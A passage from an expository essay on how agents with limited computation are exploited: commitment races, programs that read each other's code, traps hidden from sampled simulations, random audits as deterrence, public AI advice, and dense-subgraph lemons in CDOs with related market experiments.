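The agent loses because it can simulate the predictor but can't prove that the predictor's reasoning is sound. Suppose instead that the agent has less computing power than the predictor but stronger axioms. It can then prove that anything the predictor proves is true, so it can conclude that the closed box will be full if it takes only that box and empty if it takes both. The agent never finds out the contents by simulation, and it takes the closed box alone.

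Policy selection also solves the problem if the agent picks its policy before it can work out the prediction and the predictor has enough computation to follow that choice. The agent then sees that its policy will affect what goes into the closed box, so it commits to taking only that box. If f(n) is too large, the agent knows the prediction before it picks a policy and takes both boxes.

The agent's best policy depends on the predictor's rule for filling the closed box. Demski considers a predictor that fills it when at least 95% sure that the agent will take only the closed box. The agent can then take both boxes almost 5% of the time, which adds nearly $50 to its average winnings. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to its confidence, each percentage point of doubt costs the agent $10,000 and earns it only $10, so it should always take the closed box alone.

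### Committing before the other side has thought

Unlike the predictor in Newcomb's problem, an opponent may be trying to take the agent's money, and can use the same weakness to do it. Suppose two players are dividing $10. Each names an amount, and if the amounts add up to more than $10, both get nothing. The opponent submits a one-line program that always demands $9. The agent reads it, sees that the demand won't change, and asks for $1 because asking for more would leave it with nothing.

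The opponent's demand for $9 works only because the agent can foresee it. If the agent couldn't read the program, it would probably ask for $5, and the program would earn nothing. Making the demand takes the opponent hardly any computation. The cost is the risk of earning nothing from an agent that won't give in. Demanding $9 earns more on average than safely demanding $5 if more than 5/9 of agents (about 56%) give in.

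The agent can remove the profit by giving in slightly less often than that. An opponent who demands $9 then earns just under $5 on average, no more than if it had asked for half. If the opponent demands $6, the agent can give in almost five times out of six. This rule costs the agent about 44 cents on average each time it meets a $9 demand, since it gets $1 only 56% of the time. The agent must also choose the rule before it reads the opponent's program, because afterwards giving in always looks better.

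The rule deters only opponents who foresee it and care about their earnings. It also requires the two sides to agree on what is fair. If each thinks it deserves $6, the agent gives in to a demand for $6 slightly less than two-thirds of the time, and both get nothing in about a third of their meetings.

When both players can foresee each other's commitments, each wants to commit first. A commitment comes first, in the order of reasoning, if the other player takes it into account when choosing. This leads to a commitment race, in which each player has a reason to bind itself before it has thought for long. Both may then bind themselves without knowing what the other has committed to. If two programs both demand $9, for example, they get nothing.

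The race pushes an agent towards a small f(n), which exposes it to the risks of deciding based on poor beliefs. The agent could try to limit the damage by adding exceptions to its commitments, but working out good exceptions takes time. Meanwhile, it may discover that some opponent will carry out a threat regardless, and be tempted to make an exception for that opponent, which would mean giving in to the threat.

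Another defence is to avoid learning what opponents have committed to. A commitment can't influence an agent that never learns of it, so in a game of chicken, a blindfolded driver gives the other driver no reason to throw away the steering wheel. An agent could keep improving its general knowledge, including its theory of bargaining, while putting off studying what particular opponents have committed to. But it will sometimes collide with an opponent it could have avoided.

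### Programs that read each other's code

Game theorists study a simpler version of this problem in which each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's code before choosing a move. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Filan (2026) discusses this setting with Oesterheld, one of the researchers behind the auctioning agents in the previous section. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 4 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player.

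A program can cooperate if the other program's code is identical to its own and defect otherwise. If both players submit this program, they cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to a different one. But an extra space in just one of the programs makes both defect.

Programs that look for less exact signs of friendliness are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many entries searched the other program's code for particular words. He thinks the winner included those words, which take a few seconds to type, and defected anyway.

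A more careful program, DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), searches through all proofs up to k characters long and cooperates only if it finds one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, note that no opponent can exploit DupocBot, because its proof system never proves anything false.

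Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if k is large enough, even though each waits for a proof about the other. The explanation is Löb's theorem, which says that if a proof system can prove that a statement is true if provable, it can also prove the statement itself. If there were a short enough proof that both copies cooperate, each copy would find it and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The proof system can prove this from the code, so by the theorem it can prove that both cooperate. In 2019, Andrew Critch showed that a version of the theorem still holds when proofs have a maximum length.

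CupodBot, by contrast, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Duclaux and colleagues settle an open question by showing that CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot, which defects, whatever the value of k. DupocBot therefore gets 4 and CupodBot gets 0.

The result follows from the symmetry between the two programs, which are identical except that "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped. Each program looks for a proof that the other will take the other's default action. Swapping the two words turns a proof about one program into an equally long proof about the other. If either proof existed within the limit, both would, and both programs would abandon their defaults. But then what was proved would be false, so neither proof exists and both programs follow their defaults. CupodBot gets 0 points by cooperating, when it would have got 1 by defecting, and raising the limit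 for both programs doesn't help.

Oesterheld doubts that anyone can prove much about most real programs, so his agent runs the other program and copies its move. To keep two such agents from running each other forever, each has a small probability ε of cooperating without running the other program. With ε at 1%, two of these agents go through an average of 99 nested runs before they cooperate. Against a program that always defects, the agent cooperates by mistake 1% of the time. Halving ε would halve those mistakes but roughly double the running time.

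An opponent can exploit a limit on running time by submitting a slow program. In a tournament that Filan entered, the organisers disqualified any program that took too long, so an entry that ran its rivals' code risked disqualification whenever a rival's code was slow.

A complicated program is also harder to prove things about, which Filan points out is a reason to keep a program simple if it will meet others that rely on proofs. DupocBot defects against any program it can't analyse, so an opponent gains nothing by being obscure. CupodBot cooperates with such programs, so an opponent can earn 4 points by hiding its defection in complicated code.

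DupocBot's caution makes it miss out on cooperation with complicated programs that are honest. Suppose a share h of the programs that the agent can't analyse will cooperate if the agent does and defect if it doesn't, and the rest always defect. Cooperating with all of them earns the agent 3h on average, and defecting earns 1. If more than a third of them are honest, the agent does better to cooperate, even though the others will exploit it.

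## Bad outcomes placed where the agent did not look

An agent that can't analyse another program can still run it and see what happens. If each run takes time, the agent can try only some combinations of moves before it commits. An opponent who knows which combinations the agent will try can make the bad outcomes occur only in the others.

Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, study this problem in network defence. The agent defends a computer network against an opponent. It draws up a table with a row for each available defence and a column for each possible attack. Each cell takes several runs of a slow network simulator to fill in, so the agent simulates some cells and predicts the rest. It then computes an equilibrium of the completed table and uses the equilibrium defence.

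The agent can make its predictions by comparing attack programs by their "fingerprints". A fingerprint summarises what a program does in a fixed set of, say, 32 test situations. Two programs can have the same fingerprint and behave differently in all other situations.

### The trap column

Lanier and colleagues compare two games to prove that a deterministic rule for choosing cells can miss the most important attack if the rule relies only on fingerprints and earlier results.

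1. In the first game, several attacks are exact copies of one weak attack. The agent uses up its simulations without trying any cell in one of the copies' columns.
2. The second game is identical except that this column contains a trap. The trap has the same fingerprint as the weak attack, but it is the opponent's best attack.
3. In both games, the rule starts with the same fingerprints and no results, so it picks the same first cell. It also gets the same result, because the games differ only in a column it doesn't visit. The same reasoning applies to every later cell, so the rule never tries the trap.
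4. The agent predicts that the trap is weak and chooses a defence that ignores it.

These games needn't be zero-sum, so Lanier and colleagues measure exploitability as the most that either player could gain by switching strategy. In the second game, exploitability is at least η, the trap's payoff against the agent's defence minus the payoff of the attacks the agent expected. If the expected attacks have a payoff of 0.3 and the trap has a payoff of 0.9, η is 0.6. A longer search doesn't shrink this error, because the opponent can move the trap to a column that the search still misses.

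The argument requires a column that the agent's simulations never touch. Lanier and colleagues state the theorem for any budget smaller than the number of cells, but ten simulations are enough to touch every column of a 10-by-10 table. Their proof enlarges the table "if necessary", so the argument is only secure when the opponent has more possible attacks than the agent has simulations.

The proof also fails if the rule gives every untried cell some minimum chance of being picked next, because no column is then certain to stay untouched. Such a rule will almost surely reach the trap with enough simulations, but it may not with only a few. The paper's algorithm picks a cell at random 15% of the time. With 22 simulations in a 21-by-21 table, it makes about three random picks, which together have roughly a 15% chance of hitting any particular column.

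An agent can also avoid these traps without randomness by simulating every attack against the defences it plans to use. This reveals any trap that beats those defences, and traps that beat only other defences do no harm. If the agent changes its plan, it has to repeat the check. In a 21-by-21 table, the full method covers 80 of the 441 cells if each side's equilibrium strategy mixes two options, and 360 if each mixes twelve. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the agent continues until it has finished instead of stopping at a fixed budget.

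### How the algorithm performed

The algorithm, Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling, concentrates on cells that are likely to affect the equilibrium and that it can't yet predict well. Lanier and colleagues tested it on a simple game in which fingerprints predict payoffs and on a version of the Colonel Blotto game. The lists of strategies grew over twelve rounds, and the agent could simulate 5% of the payoff table in each round. The table below gives the final exploitability, averaged over sixteen trials, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1.

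| Method | Simple game | Colonel Blotto | Simulator runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling | 0.024 | 0.082 | 256 |
| Minimum-regret-first search | 0.091 | 0.222 | 256 |
| Random cells, same guess for all others | 0.113 | 0.293 | 256 |
| Simulating every cell | 0.036 | 0.045 | 784 |

The algorithm matched a full simulation on the simple game using a third as many runs (its small lead wasn't statistically significant), but did worse on Colonel Blotto. It had the lowest exploitability at the smallest budgets on two network-defence simulators, but did no better than simpler methods on a third simulator.

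None of these games contained a deliberate trap. Varying the share of random picks from zero to 30% made little difference, and having none was sometimes best. Lanier and colleagues keep the random picks as "insurance". Their appendix mentions a separate test on games with a trap, but the paper doesn't give the results, so how well random picks protect against traps is unknown.

Proving that a defence is safe takes far more computation than finding a good one. On the simple game, simulating the 80 important cells four times each reduced exploitability to 0.017, but the paper's method could at best guarantee that it was below about 0.48. Guaranteeing exploitability of at most 0.05 would take 32,640 simulator runs, about 18 times as many as it takes to simulate every cell four times.

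### Thirty checks and one trap

Suppose there are 100 cells and the agent can check 30 of them. The opponent pays $1 to turn one cell into a trap. If the agent checks that cell, it avoids the trap. Otherwise it falls in and loses $10 to the opponent.

If the agent always checks the same 30 cells and the opponent knows which, the opponent puts the trap in one of the other 70. The agent loses $10 every time and the opponent nets $9. If the agent instead picks 30 cells at random, it misses the trap 70% of the time, wherever the trap is. The agent's expected loss falls to $7 and the opponent's expected profit to $6.

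Checking some cells more often than others wouldn't help. The chances of checking each cell add up to 30, so at least one cell has a chance of 30% or less, and the opponent would put the bad outcome there. Leaving aside the placing cost, V is therefore −$7, and the known deterministic rule has an exploitability of $3. Randomising protects the agent against the worst case, as it did with Ortega and Lee's imaginary adversary.

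The opponent may know the odds, but it mustn't see the draw before it places the trap. A deterministic rule with a secret key would work equally well as long as the opponent couldn't figure out the key.

An opponent can also fool a predictable agent at the points the agent examines. Suppose the agent judges a plan by running a sample of the computations that show how the plan might turn out. An opponent who can foresee the sample can make the plan look good in the sampled cases and fail in all the others. The agent can prevent this by choosing the sample at random.

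Randomness saves only $3 here, but it can save much more in large games. Khachiyan and Grigoriadis's *A sublinear-time randomized approximation algorithm for matrix games* considers zero-sum games with n moves on each side. A deterministic method must examine a number of payoffs proportional to n² to find nearly optimal strategies, whereas their randomised method takes time that grows like n log n.

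The gap is even wider with many players. *The Query Complexity of Correlated Equilibria* (Hart and Nisan, 2013) studies equilibria in which a mediator recommends a move to each player and nobody gains by disobeying. For 100 players with two moves each, a randomised method needs fewer than four million payoff queries on average to get within 0.1 of such an equilibrium, although the game has about 10^30 outcomes. The number of queries that any deterministic method needs grows exponentially with the number of players.

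Random checks don't help much if the agent insists on an exact answer. *Finding Approximate Nash Equilibria of Bimatrix Games via Payoff Queries* (Fearnley and Savani, 2013) hides a column in which the opponent always wins among columns in which the opponent wins in every row but one. To rule out a column, the agent must find its one exceptional row, and random guessing is slow. Deterministic methods can be efficient in special cases. *Query-Efficient Algorithm to Find all Nash Equilibria* (2023) cites one that needs only about n queries when the game has a strict saddle point, a payoff that is uniquely the smallest in its row and the largest in its column.

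### How many checks deter the opponent

With 30 random checks, the opponent still makes money. Let q be the chance that the agent checks any given cell, c the placing cost and F a penalty that the opponent pays if the agent finds the trap. The opponent expects

10(1 − q) − qF − c,

which is positive unless q is at least (10 − c)/(10 + F). With a placing cost of $1 and no penalty, it breaks even at 90 checks, so only a higher number deters it. Other values move the break-even number as follows.

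| Placing cost | No penalty | $10 penalty | $20 penalty | $90 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 90 | 45 | 30 | 9 |
| $4 | 60 | 30 | 20 | 6 |
| $7 | 30 | 15 | 10 | 3 |

An agent limited to 30 checks can therefore deter the opponent with a penalty slightly above $20 or by making traps cost more than $7 to place. Deterrence is harder when the opponent can reuse a trap. If ten copies of the agent face the same trap and draw their checks separately, the placing cost falls to 10 cents per copy, and the break-even number without a penalty rises to 99.

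In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) derive a general form of this threshold for institutions such as lenders, whose applicants may fake their details. Cheating stops when the chance of detection, multiplied by the difference in payoff between succeeding and getting caught, is at least the net gain from undetected cheating. In the trap example, this means q(10 + F) ≥ 10 − c. Only this product matters, so rare checks with a large penalty deter cheating as well as frequent checks with a small one.

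The institution's combination of penalties and checks may matter to other people, because checks sometimes flag honest applicants. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a firm prefers severe penalties and few checks if it doesn't bear this harm, while a planner who counts the harm prefers the reverse. Penalties can also hurt whoever imposes them. In *Audit Games* (2013), Blocki, Christin and colleagues give the example of a hospital where high fines for privacy violations create a fearful workplace and reduce productivity.

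Deterrence also requires the agent to keep checking after the traps have stopped, even though the checks no longer find anything. In the think-or-guess game, the agent couldn't commit to this, so both sides randomised. In Blocki and colleagues' model, the auditor can publicly commit to its odds of checking. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes an inspector with fewer inspections than periods to cover. If the inspector can commit to a random schedule, the other party obeys the law as long as any inspections remain.

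Commitment can make many checks worthwhile when a few are not. In the example with a $1 placing cost and no penalty, each check below the threshold reduces the agent's expected loss by 10 cents. If a check costs 10.5 cents, 30 checks cost $3.15 and save only $3. But 91 checks cost about $9.56 and save the full $10, because the opponent no longer places a trap.

### Giving both sides the same advice

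An agent that can't find its best strategy might ask a more powerful AI. The opponent can ask too, and the AI may be unable to tell them apart. Someone who wants to upset a coworker, for example, can claim to be the target and ask what tactics to expect. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) ask whether an AI could give advice that helps the agent defend itself without also helping the opponent.

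In the main model, the agent and the opponent play a zero-sum game once, and both know all the payoffs. Both can solve systems of linear equations, a task that many processors can share and finish quickly. But they may be unable to find an optimal strategy, which is as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time and probably requires a long sequence of steps. The AI has no such limit, but its advice is public.

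Suppose each side has 1,000 moves and the AI publishes the agent's optimal strategy, which uses ten of the agent's moves. The opponent can work out its own optimal strategy from the published one.

1. It calculates how each of its 1,000 moves does against the published strategy and keeps those that do best. In almost all games, there will be exactly ten.
2. Its own optimal odds must make the agent's ten moves equally good for the agent. This gives ten equations, and the requirement that the odds add up to 1 gives another.
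3. It solves these eleven equations for the ten odds and the value of the game.

Mattsson and colleagues conclude that three conditions can't all hold if the opponent can compute at least as much as the agent:

- The AI always gives the agent enough information to compute its optimal strategy.
- In at least one game, the opponent still can't compute its own.
- Both sides receive the same advice and everything they need to interpret it.

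Any two of the conditions can hold together if the opponent can't solve every game without help. The AI can advise the agent privately, advise everyone or say nothing. The assumption about the opponent depends on an unproved conjecture that some polynomial-time problems are harder than solving linear equations.

The theorem is about what the opponent can compute, which may not affect what the agent loses. An agent that plays its optimal strategy earns at least V on average, even if the opponent plays optimally. Another of the paper's examples shows the difference. The agent divides guards of different strengths between two sites, and the opponent attacks one site with a force equal to half the guards' total strength. The winner gets 1 and the loser −1. A tie at the first site is worth zero on average, and the agent wins a tie at the second. Finding an exactly even split of the guards is NP-complete.

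Without an even split, the agent can guarantee itself only zero. If the AI publishes one, the agent can use it two-thirds of the time and put more than half its strength at the first site the rest of the time, which earns 1/3 on average whichever site the opponent attacks. Publishing the split also lets the opponent compute its optimal strategy, but the agent is still better off than without the advice. Private advice could help more, because if the opponent didn't know about the split and attacked each site half the time, the agent could always use the split and earn 1/2.

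Public advice can be useless when the players lack information rather than computation. Mattsson and colleagues describe two players who each search one of two places for treasure worth 1. If only one player picks the right place, that player gets all the treasure. Otherwise, the two split it equally. If the agent is the only player told the location, it gets 3/4 on average. If both players are told, each gets 1/2, which is what they would average without advice.

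In games that aren't zero-sum, public advice can hurt the agent. In one example, the agent is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the opponent, not knowing which, makes a minor attack that leaves the agent with a payoff of 2. An AI trying to help will reveal when the agent is strong, which prevents any attack and raises the payoff to 3. But the opponent then takes silence as a sign of weakness and makes a major attack, leaving a weak agent with −10. The agent's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5.

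The AI can avoid the impossibility result if it can find out who is asking. Mattsson and colleagues suggest vetting users, encrypting advice so that only the agent can read it, or asking questions that a genuine target could answer more easily than an attacker. An opponent might still invent answers or behave well for several rounds, and has reason to whenever the advice is worth more to it than the effort of pretending.

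## Financial products too complex for the buyer to check

An opponent can set a trap in plain view if recognising it takes more computation than the agent has. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) describes how this could happen with securities built from mortgages. The opponent is a bank that knows which of its mortgages are bad, and the agent is a buyer who doesn't. The bank mixes all its mortgages into many products and publishes the contents of each.

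An artificial contract can easily have a value that the buyer can't compute, as with the bet on the last digit of a prime factor. Nobody trades such contracts, so Arora and colleagues look for the same effect in products that banks sell.

### Putting the bad mortgages together

Economists call a bad asset a lemon, after George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars. If one car in five is worthless and the rest are worth $1,000, a buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $800. Owners of good cars may refuse to sell at that price, which leaves only lemons on the market.

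A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, can ease this problem for mortgages. The bank pools many mortgages, sells the first claim on the payments (the senior tranche) and keeps the rest (the junior tranche). The junior tranche absorbs the first losses, so the value of the senior tranche depends much less on how many mortgages are bad. The economist Peter DeMarzo showed in 2005 that with one very large pool, the bank's private knowledge does almost no harm. Arora and colleagues ask what happens when the bank has too many mortgages for one pool.

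The model has N classes of mortgages. A class might be loans in one state to borrowers with similar credit scores. Every mortgage in a lemon class defaults, while each mortgage in a good class defaults with probability one half. The agent knows that the number of lemon classes is between 0 and 2n, but only the opponent knows which classes are lemons. The opponent creates M products, each containing D mortgages from D different classes. The simplest kind, a binary CDO, pays a fixed sum unless defaults exceed a threshold, in which case it pays nothing.

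Suppose there are 1,000 classes and 1,000 products with 100 mortgages each, and a product fails if more than 65 of its mortgages default. Without lemons, a product has roughly a one in 1,100 chance of failing. Suppose instead that 50 classes are lemons. If the opponent assigns mortgages at random, each product gets about five from lemon classes, and four or five of the 1,000 products fail. If it puts 40 lemon mortgages into each of 125 products and none into the others, about 110 products fail. The opponent keeps whatever the mortgages pay beyond what it owes on the products, so it profits from every extra failure.

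The number of defaults in a pool of D mortgages normally varies by about √D/2, so a number of lemons equal to a few times √D is enough to make a product fail. That is a large share of a pool of 100 mortgages but a small share of a very large pool. With 10,000 mortgages and a failure threshold of 5,150 defaults, 600 lemons would make failure almost certain.

### Looking for the trap

The contents of the products form a bipartite graph, a diagram with one row of points for the products and another for classes of mortgage. The only lines run from each product to the classes it draws on. The trap is a dense subgraph, a group of products and a group of classes with far more lines between them than chance would produce.

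The agent can look for this pattern without knowing which classes are lemons, by checking whether any group of classes turns up too often in any group of products. A random assignment would almost never produce such a pattern, so finding one reveals that the opponent planted it. But in the example with 1,000 classes, there are about 10^85 groups of 50 to check.

A much faster check works for that example, though. Two randomly filled products have about 10 classes in common, whereas two products in the trap have about 36. A computer can therefore identify the products in the trap by comparing all 499,500 pairs, which takes seconds.

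To avoid this kind of check, the opponent needs a larger market and a less conspicuous trap. Arora and colleagues assume that when the numbers are large enough, no polynomial-time method can tell these two cases apart:

- Every product draws its D classes at random.
- The opponent picks m products and 2n classes at random. Each of the m products draws d of its classes from the 2n and the rest at random.

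Telling them apart is the planted dense subgraph problem. The opponent wants m to be large, but larger traps are easier to find. Two of the best methods, counting short loops in the graph and semidefinite programming, fail when (md²/n)² is much smaller than MD²/N. Since d is close to √D, the opponent can hide a trap of up to about n√(M/N) products from both methods, ignoring logarithmic factors.

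Rigging the products takes hardly more computation than assigning the mortgages honestly, because the opponent only has to put more of the bad mortgages into the products it picked. The rigging therefore mostly requires learning which mortgages are bad and risking getting caught.

### The lemon cost

Arora and colleagues measure the damage by

lemon cost = E[payoff with no lemons] − min E[payoff with 2n lemon classes],

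where E is the expected payoff of all the products together. The minimum runs over every possible set of 2n lemon classes, because the opponent can arrange the products so that the real lemons do the most harm. If the opponent sells the mortgages without bundling them, the lemon cost is n, since each of the 2n lemon classes pays half a unit less than a good one.

An agent with unlimited computation can reject any portfolio that contains a trap, so it faces only the lemon cost of an honest one. An agent limited to polynomial time can't tell the two kinds of portfolio apart, so it may face the higher lemon cost of one with a trap. The formulas below leave out constant factors.

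| Product | Unlimited computation | Polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| Binary CDO | n·N/(M√D) | n√(N/M) |
| Tranched CDO | n·N/(MD) | n√(N/(MD)) |
| Binary CDO² | close to 0 | N/4 |
| Tranched CDO² | close to 0 | n√(N/(MD)) |

With four times as many classes as products and 400 mortgages in each product, the formulas for a binary CDO give lemon costs of 0.2n and 2n. The second figure is twice the cost of selling the lemons directly, because a failed product pays nothing for its good mortgages either. In a tranched CDO, the agent loses only the defaults beyond the threshold, so the lemon cost can't exceed n. With the same inputs, the formulas for a tranched CDO give 0.01n and 0.1n.

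A CDO² is a CDO whose assets are other CDOs. The paper's binary version pays N/4, half of what the mortgages would earn without lemons, unless the number of inner CDOs that fail exceeds a limit. The limit is halfway between the expected number of failures with a trap and the expected number without one. In a large enough market, a trap therefore changes the CDO² from one that almost always pays to one that almost never does.

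### Demanding a discount

An agent that can't find a trap can still suspect one and offer less, or refuse to buy, as with the scrambled string. Arora and colleagues analyze this response using a version of DeMarzo's model. In it, the bank values a dollar's worth of mortgages at 90 cents because it has other uses for the cash. Up to 20% of the classes may be lemons, and the bank knows that 10% are.

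The bank can show confidence in its products by keeping a share of each, which would be expensive if they were bad. Let f be the products' expected payoff and f₀ the lowest payoff the agent thinks possible. In equilibrium, the bank sells a share (f₀/f)^10 of each product, and the agent pays what that share is worth. The table shows the resulting shares and the profit the bank loses because the agent can't see the quality of the mortgages. All amounts are relative to the value of a portfolio without lemons.

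| What the bank offers | f₀ | f | Share sold | Bank's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages without bundling | 0.80 | 0.90 | 31% | 6.2% |
| One tranched CDO | 0.80 | 0.80 | 100% | 1.0% |
| Many CDOs, agent with unlimited computation | 0.75 | 0.76 | 88% | 2.3% |
| Many CDOs, agent with limited computation | 0.60 | 0.80 | 6% | 8.5% |
| Nothing | – | – | 0% | 9.0% |

Because the agent has to allow for a trap, f₀ falls and the bank can sell almost nothing. The bank would do better to sell the mortgages without bundling them. Arora and colleagues chose illustrative values of f₀ and f for the two cases with many CDOs, so only the direction of the change applies to other markets.

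In this equilibrium the agent pays a fair price, so it loses no money on average. The bank bears the loss, even if it is honest. *Technical Perspective*, a commentary published alongside a shorter version of the paper, describes two possible outcomes: sellers fool the buyers and make excess profits, or the buyers know not to trust sellers. It adds that buyers and rating agencies may be unaware of their own computational limits, in which case they wouldn't ask for the discount.

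### Catching the opponent afterwards

An honest bank can't easily prove that it is honest, because no one knows a short, general way to prove that a graph has no dense subgraph. The agent might instead wait for the results and complain if it then finds a trap.

In the paper's main model, a buyer can check for tampering once it is known which mortgages defaulted. Every mortgage in a lemon class defaults, which would almost never happen in a large good class, so the buyer can identify the lemons and check whether a few products contained most of them. *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a Princeton CITP blog post introducing the paper, is therefore too sweeping when it says that a buyer who has lost money can't prove tampering.

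The claim holds better in a variant where the lemons are less obvious. Default rates range from 20% to 80% in good classes and from 50% to 80% in bad ones, so half of the good classes look just like bad ones. Arora and colleagues show that finding the trap can remain infeasible even after the outcomes are known, though this result relies on another unproved assumption and a slightly different way of building the graph. In that version, the agent can tell that the graph isn't random but can't tell which products the opponent rigged.

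If dense subgraphs can be detected, a contract could fine the opponent for any that are found. But banks assemble products under many constraints and might create a dense subgraph without knowing it, so an agent could search for one just to collect the fine. If the contract instead refunded the price, anyone who knew about the dense subgraph could wait to see how the product performs before deciding whether to reveal it.

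### Designs that resist tampering

The seller can plant a trap only if it controls which mortgages go into which pool. Arora and colleagues suggest that a trusted public authority could generate random numbers to assign them. A reader of the Princeton post proposed letting the buyer pick from a menu of mortgages, or having one side supply the random numbers and the other the rule for using them. But real banks have constraints to satisfy when they fill a pool, and a random assignment may violate them.

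Another approach is to change how the product pays. An ordinary CDO's payout depends on the total number of defaults, which the bank can shift with a small multiple of √D lemons. Arora and colleagues propose payouts that the bank could change only by controlling many more of the mortgages, so that the trap would be dense enough for existing algorithms to find. They don't give the construction, and they claim only that it works in their simple model. A follow-up paper, *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (2010), gives ways of bundling mortgages that provably spread them almost as evenly as chance would, so the bank gains little by choosing where to put the lemons.

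### Does the argument hold for real markets?

The lemon costs for an agent with unlimited computation follow from theorems about random graphs. The costs for a limited agent depend on the planted dense subgraph problem being hard, which nobody has proved. That assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, and a better algorithm would reduce both the size of the trap an opponent could hide and the lemon cost. *Planted Models for the Densest k-Subgraph Problem* (Khanna and Louis, 2020) reports that, for the related problem of finding the densest group of k points in an arbitrary graph, the best known method is guaranteed only to come within a factor of roughly the fourth root of the number of points, or about 10 for a graph of 10,000 points.

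Some early critics pointed out that computers often solve NP-hard problems in practice. *Dense-Subset Break-the-Bank Challenge* (2009), a blog post that offered code for generating test cases, replies that the paper assumes the problem is hard on average, not only in rare worst cases. Keith Irwin, a critic on the Princeton blog, asked whether the agent could settle for an approximate price. Under the same assumption, the agent could not compute an estimate good enough to separate trapped portfolios from honest ones, because doing so would solve the problem the paper assumes is infeasible.

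Irwin's other, stronger objection is that the paper never calculates how long the check would take for real CDOs, and an exponential search can be quick if the numbers are small. Boaz Barak, a co-author, conceded that the paper didn't study actual products. He argued that real products should be harder to check because they are more complicated than the model. He also argued that in practice buyers only ran simple simulations, which would miss a trap.

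Greater complexity doesn't make up for small numbers, however. In the paper's suggested settings for a CDO², each inner CDO holds D = N^0.3 mortgages, where N is the number of mortgage classes, and a trapped one contains 6√D lemons. The lemons fit only if D is at least 36, which requires about 154,000 classes. Other settings may work with fewer, and according to the paper most of its effects appear once the numbers reach the thousands, but it doesn't show that any real market was large enough. Barak's point about simulations doesn't depend on size, because if buyers never look for a trap, an opponent can use one as crude as the 125 products in the example.

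Anyone who knows which mortgages are lemons can probably profit from that more directly than by hiding them in a CDO, according to Costeanu, a user of a quantitative finance forum. He was replying to UVAstudent (2010), who had posted *Computational Complexity and Financial Derivatives* to ask for opinions of the paper. Costeanu added that an employee who hid losses in a CDO would struggle to earn a bonus for it, because the gain wouldn't appear on the bank's books. UVAstudent replied that a bank that sells everything it creates rewards volume, so the employee wouldn't have to convince anyone of the gain.

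The shorter version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* mentions a case that fits Costeanu's first point. In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Goldman Sachs had worked with Paulson, a short-seller, to select particularly bad mortgages for a product called Abacus. Two banks that bought parts of it lost almost $1 billion within months. They lacked information about how Goldman had selected the mortgages, so more computation might not have helped.

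### Complex products for European households

Nobody has shown that a bank planted a dense subgraph. Arora and colleagues warn that historical data may not be enough to tell whether any bank did, because sellers' trades aren't on public record. Researchers have instead studied whether more complex products are generally worse for buyers.

The largest study covers retail structured products, which are investments for households that pay according to a formula, often based on share prices. In *Catering to Investors Through Security Design*, Célérier and Vallée (2017) analysed the text of the payoff formulas of 55,000 products issued in Europe from 2002 to 2010 to measure each product's complexity, risk and headline rate, which is the return it offers in the best case. A bank can raise the headline rate by adding conditions, such as one that cancels the investor's protection against losses if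 a share price falls below some level on any day before the product matures.

More complex products had higher headline rates and more risk, and they appeared more profitable for the banks that sold them. Complexity increased over the period, while headline rates fell less than ordinary interest rates. In an earlier version of the study (Célérier and Vallée, 2015), complex products also performed worse afterwards and exposed investors to a total loss more often. The average return was positive, but the returns weren't adjusted for risk, so they don't show how much investors overpaid.

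These results are correlations, and several explanations fit them. Buyers may have been unable to work out what the formulas were worth, or they may have looked only at the headline rate and never tried. Célérier and Vallée favour the second kind of explanation, in which banks cater to investors who want high yields and complexity is a by-product. Vokata (2022) suggests that some investors may also value features researchers can't observe, which makes it hard to conclude that banks designed the products to exploit unsophisticated customers.

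Professional buyers also disagree about what complex products are worth. Arora and colleagues cite earlier research in which sophisticated investment banks' valuations of the same product differed by as much as 17%. Limited computation could produce such a gap, but so could different assumptions about the assets.

### Laboratory markets

An experiment can rule out some of these explanations, because the researchers decide what the goods are worth. In Kalaycı and Potters (2011), *Buyer confusion and market prices*, two sellers each set a price and chose how many attributes their good would have. All buyers had the same preferences. Extra attributes cost the seller nothing and added no value to the good, but they made it harder to evaluate.

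In Kalaycı and Potters's experiment, buyers made more bad choices and prices were higher when goods had more attributes. Kalaycı and Potters also ran the market with robot buyers that always made the best choice. Prices and profits were lower with the robots, so the sellers' extra earnings depended on the human buyers' mistakes. *Price complexity and buyer confusion in markets* (Kalaycı, 2015) reports a later experiment in which the goods were identical and sellers could split a price into as many as three parts. Sellers with high prices chose complicated tariffs more often than sellers with low prices.

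In the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Price complexity in laboratory markets* (2024), splitting a single price into 16 sub-prices raised the average price buyers paid by more than 70% and the frequency of mistakes from about 1% to more than 17%. Sellers could win customers by making their prices more confusing, so competition did not necessarily push prices down.

These experiments show that sellers can profit from complexity that costs them nothing, but not that the buyers' problem was computationally hard in the sense of Arora and colleagues. Anyone with a calculator can add 16 numbers, so the mistakes probably came from limited time, attention or patience. In the think-or-guess game, this corresponds to sellers raising the buyers' thinking cost. If the hardness assumption is true, even a computer couldn't feasibly find a planted dense subgraph.

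A closer test would use securities whose values are the answers to hard problems. The University of Melbourne's *Asset pricing and computational complexity* describes research in which valuing a firm means solving a computationally hard problem about its projects. The researchers study how that hardness affects prices and the spread of information, and report several market designs that significantly improve how well participants solve the problem.

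## Traps in chess, poker and Go

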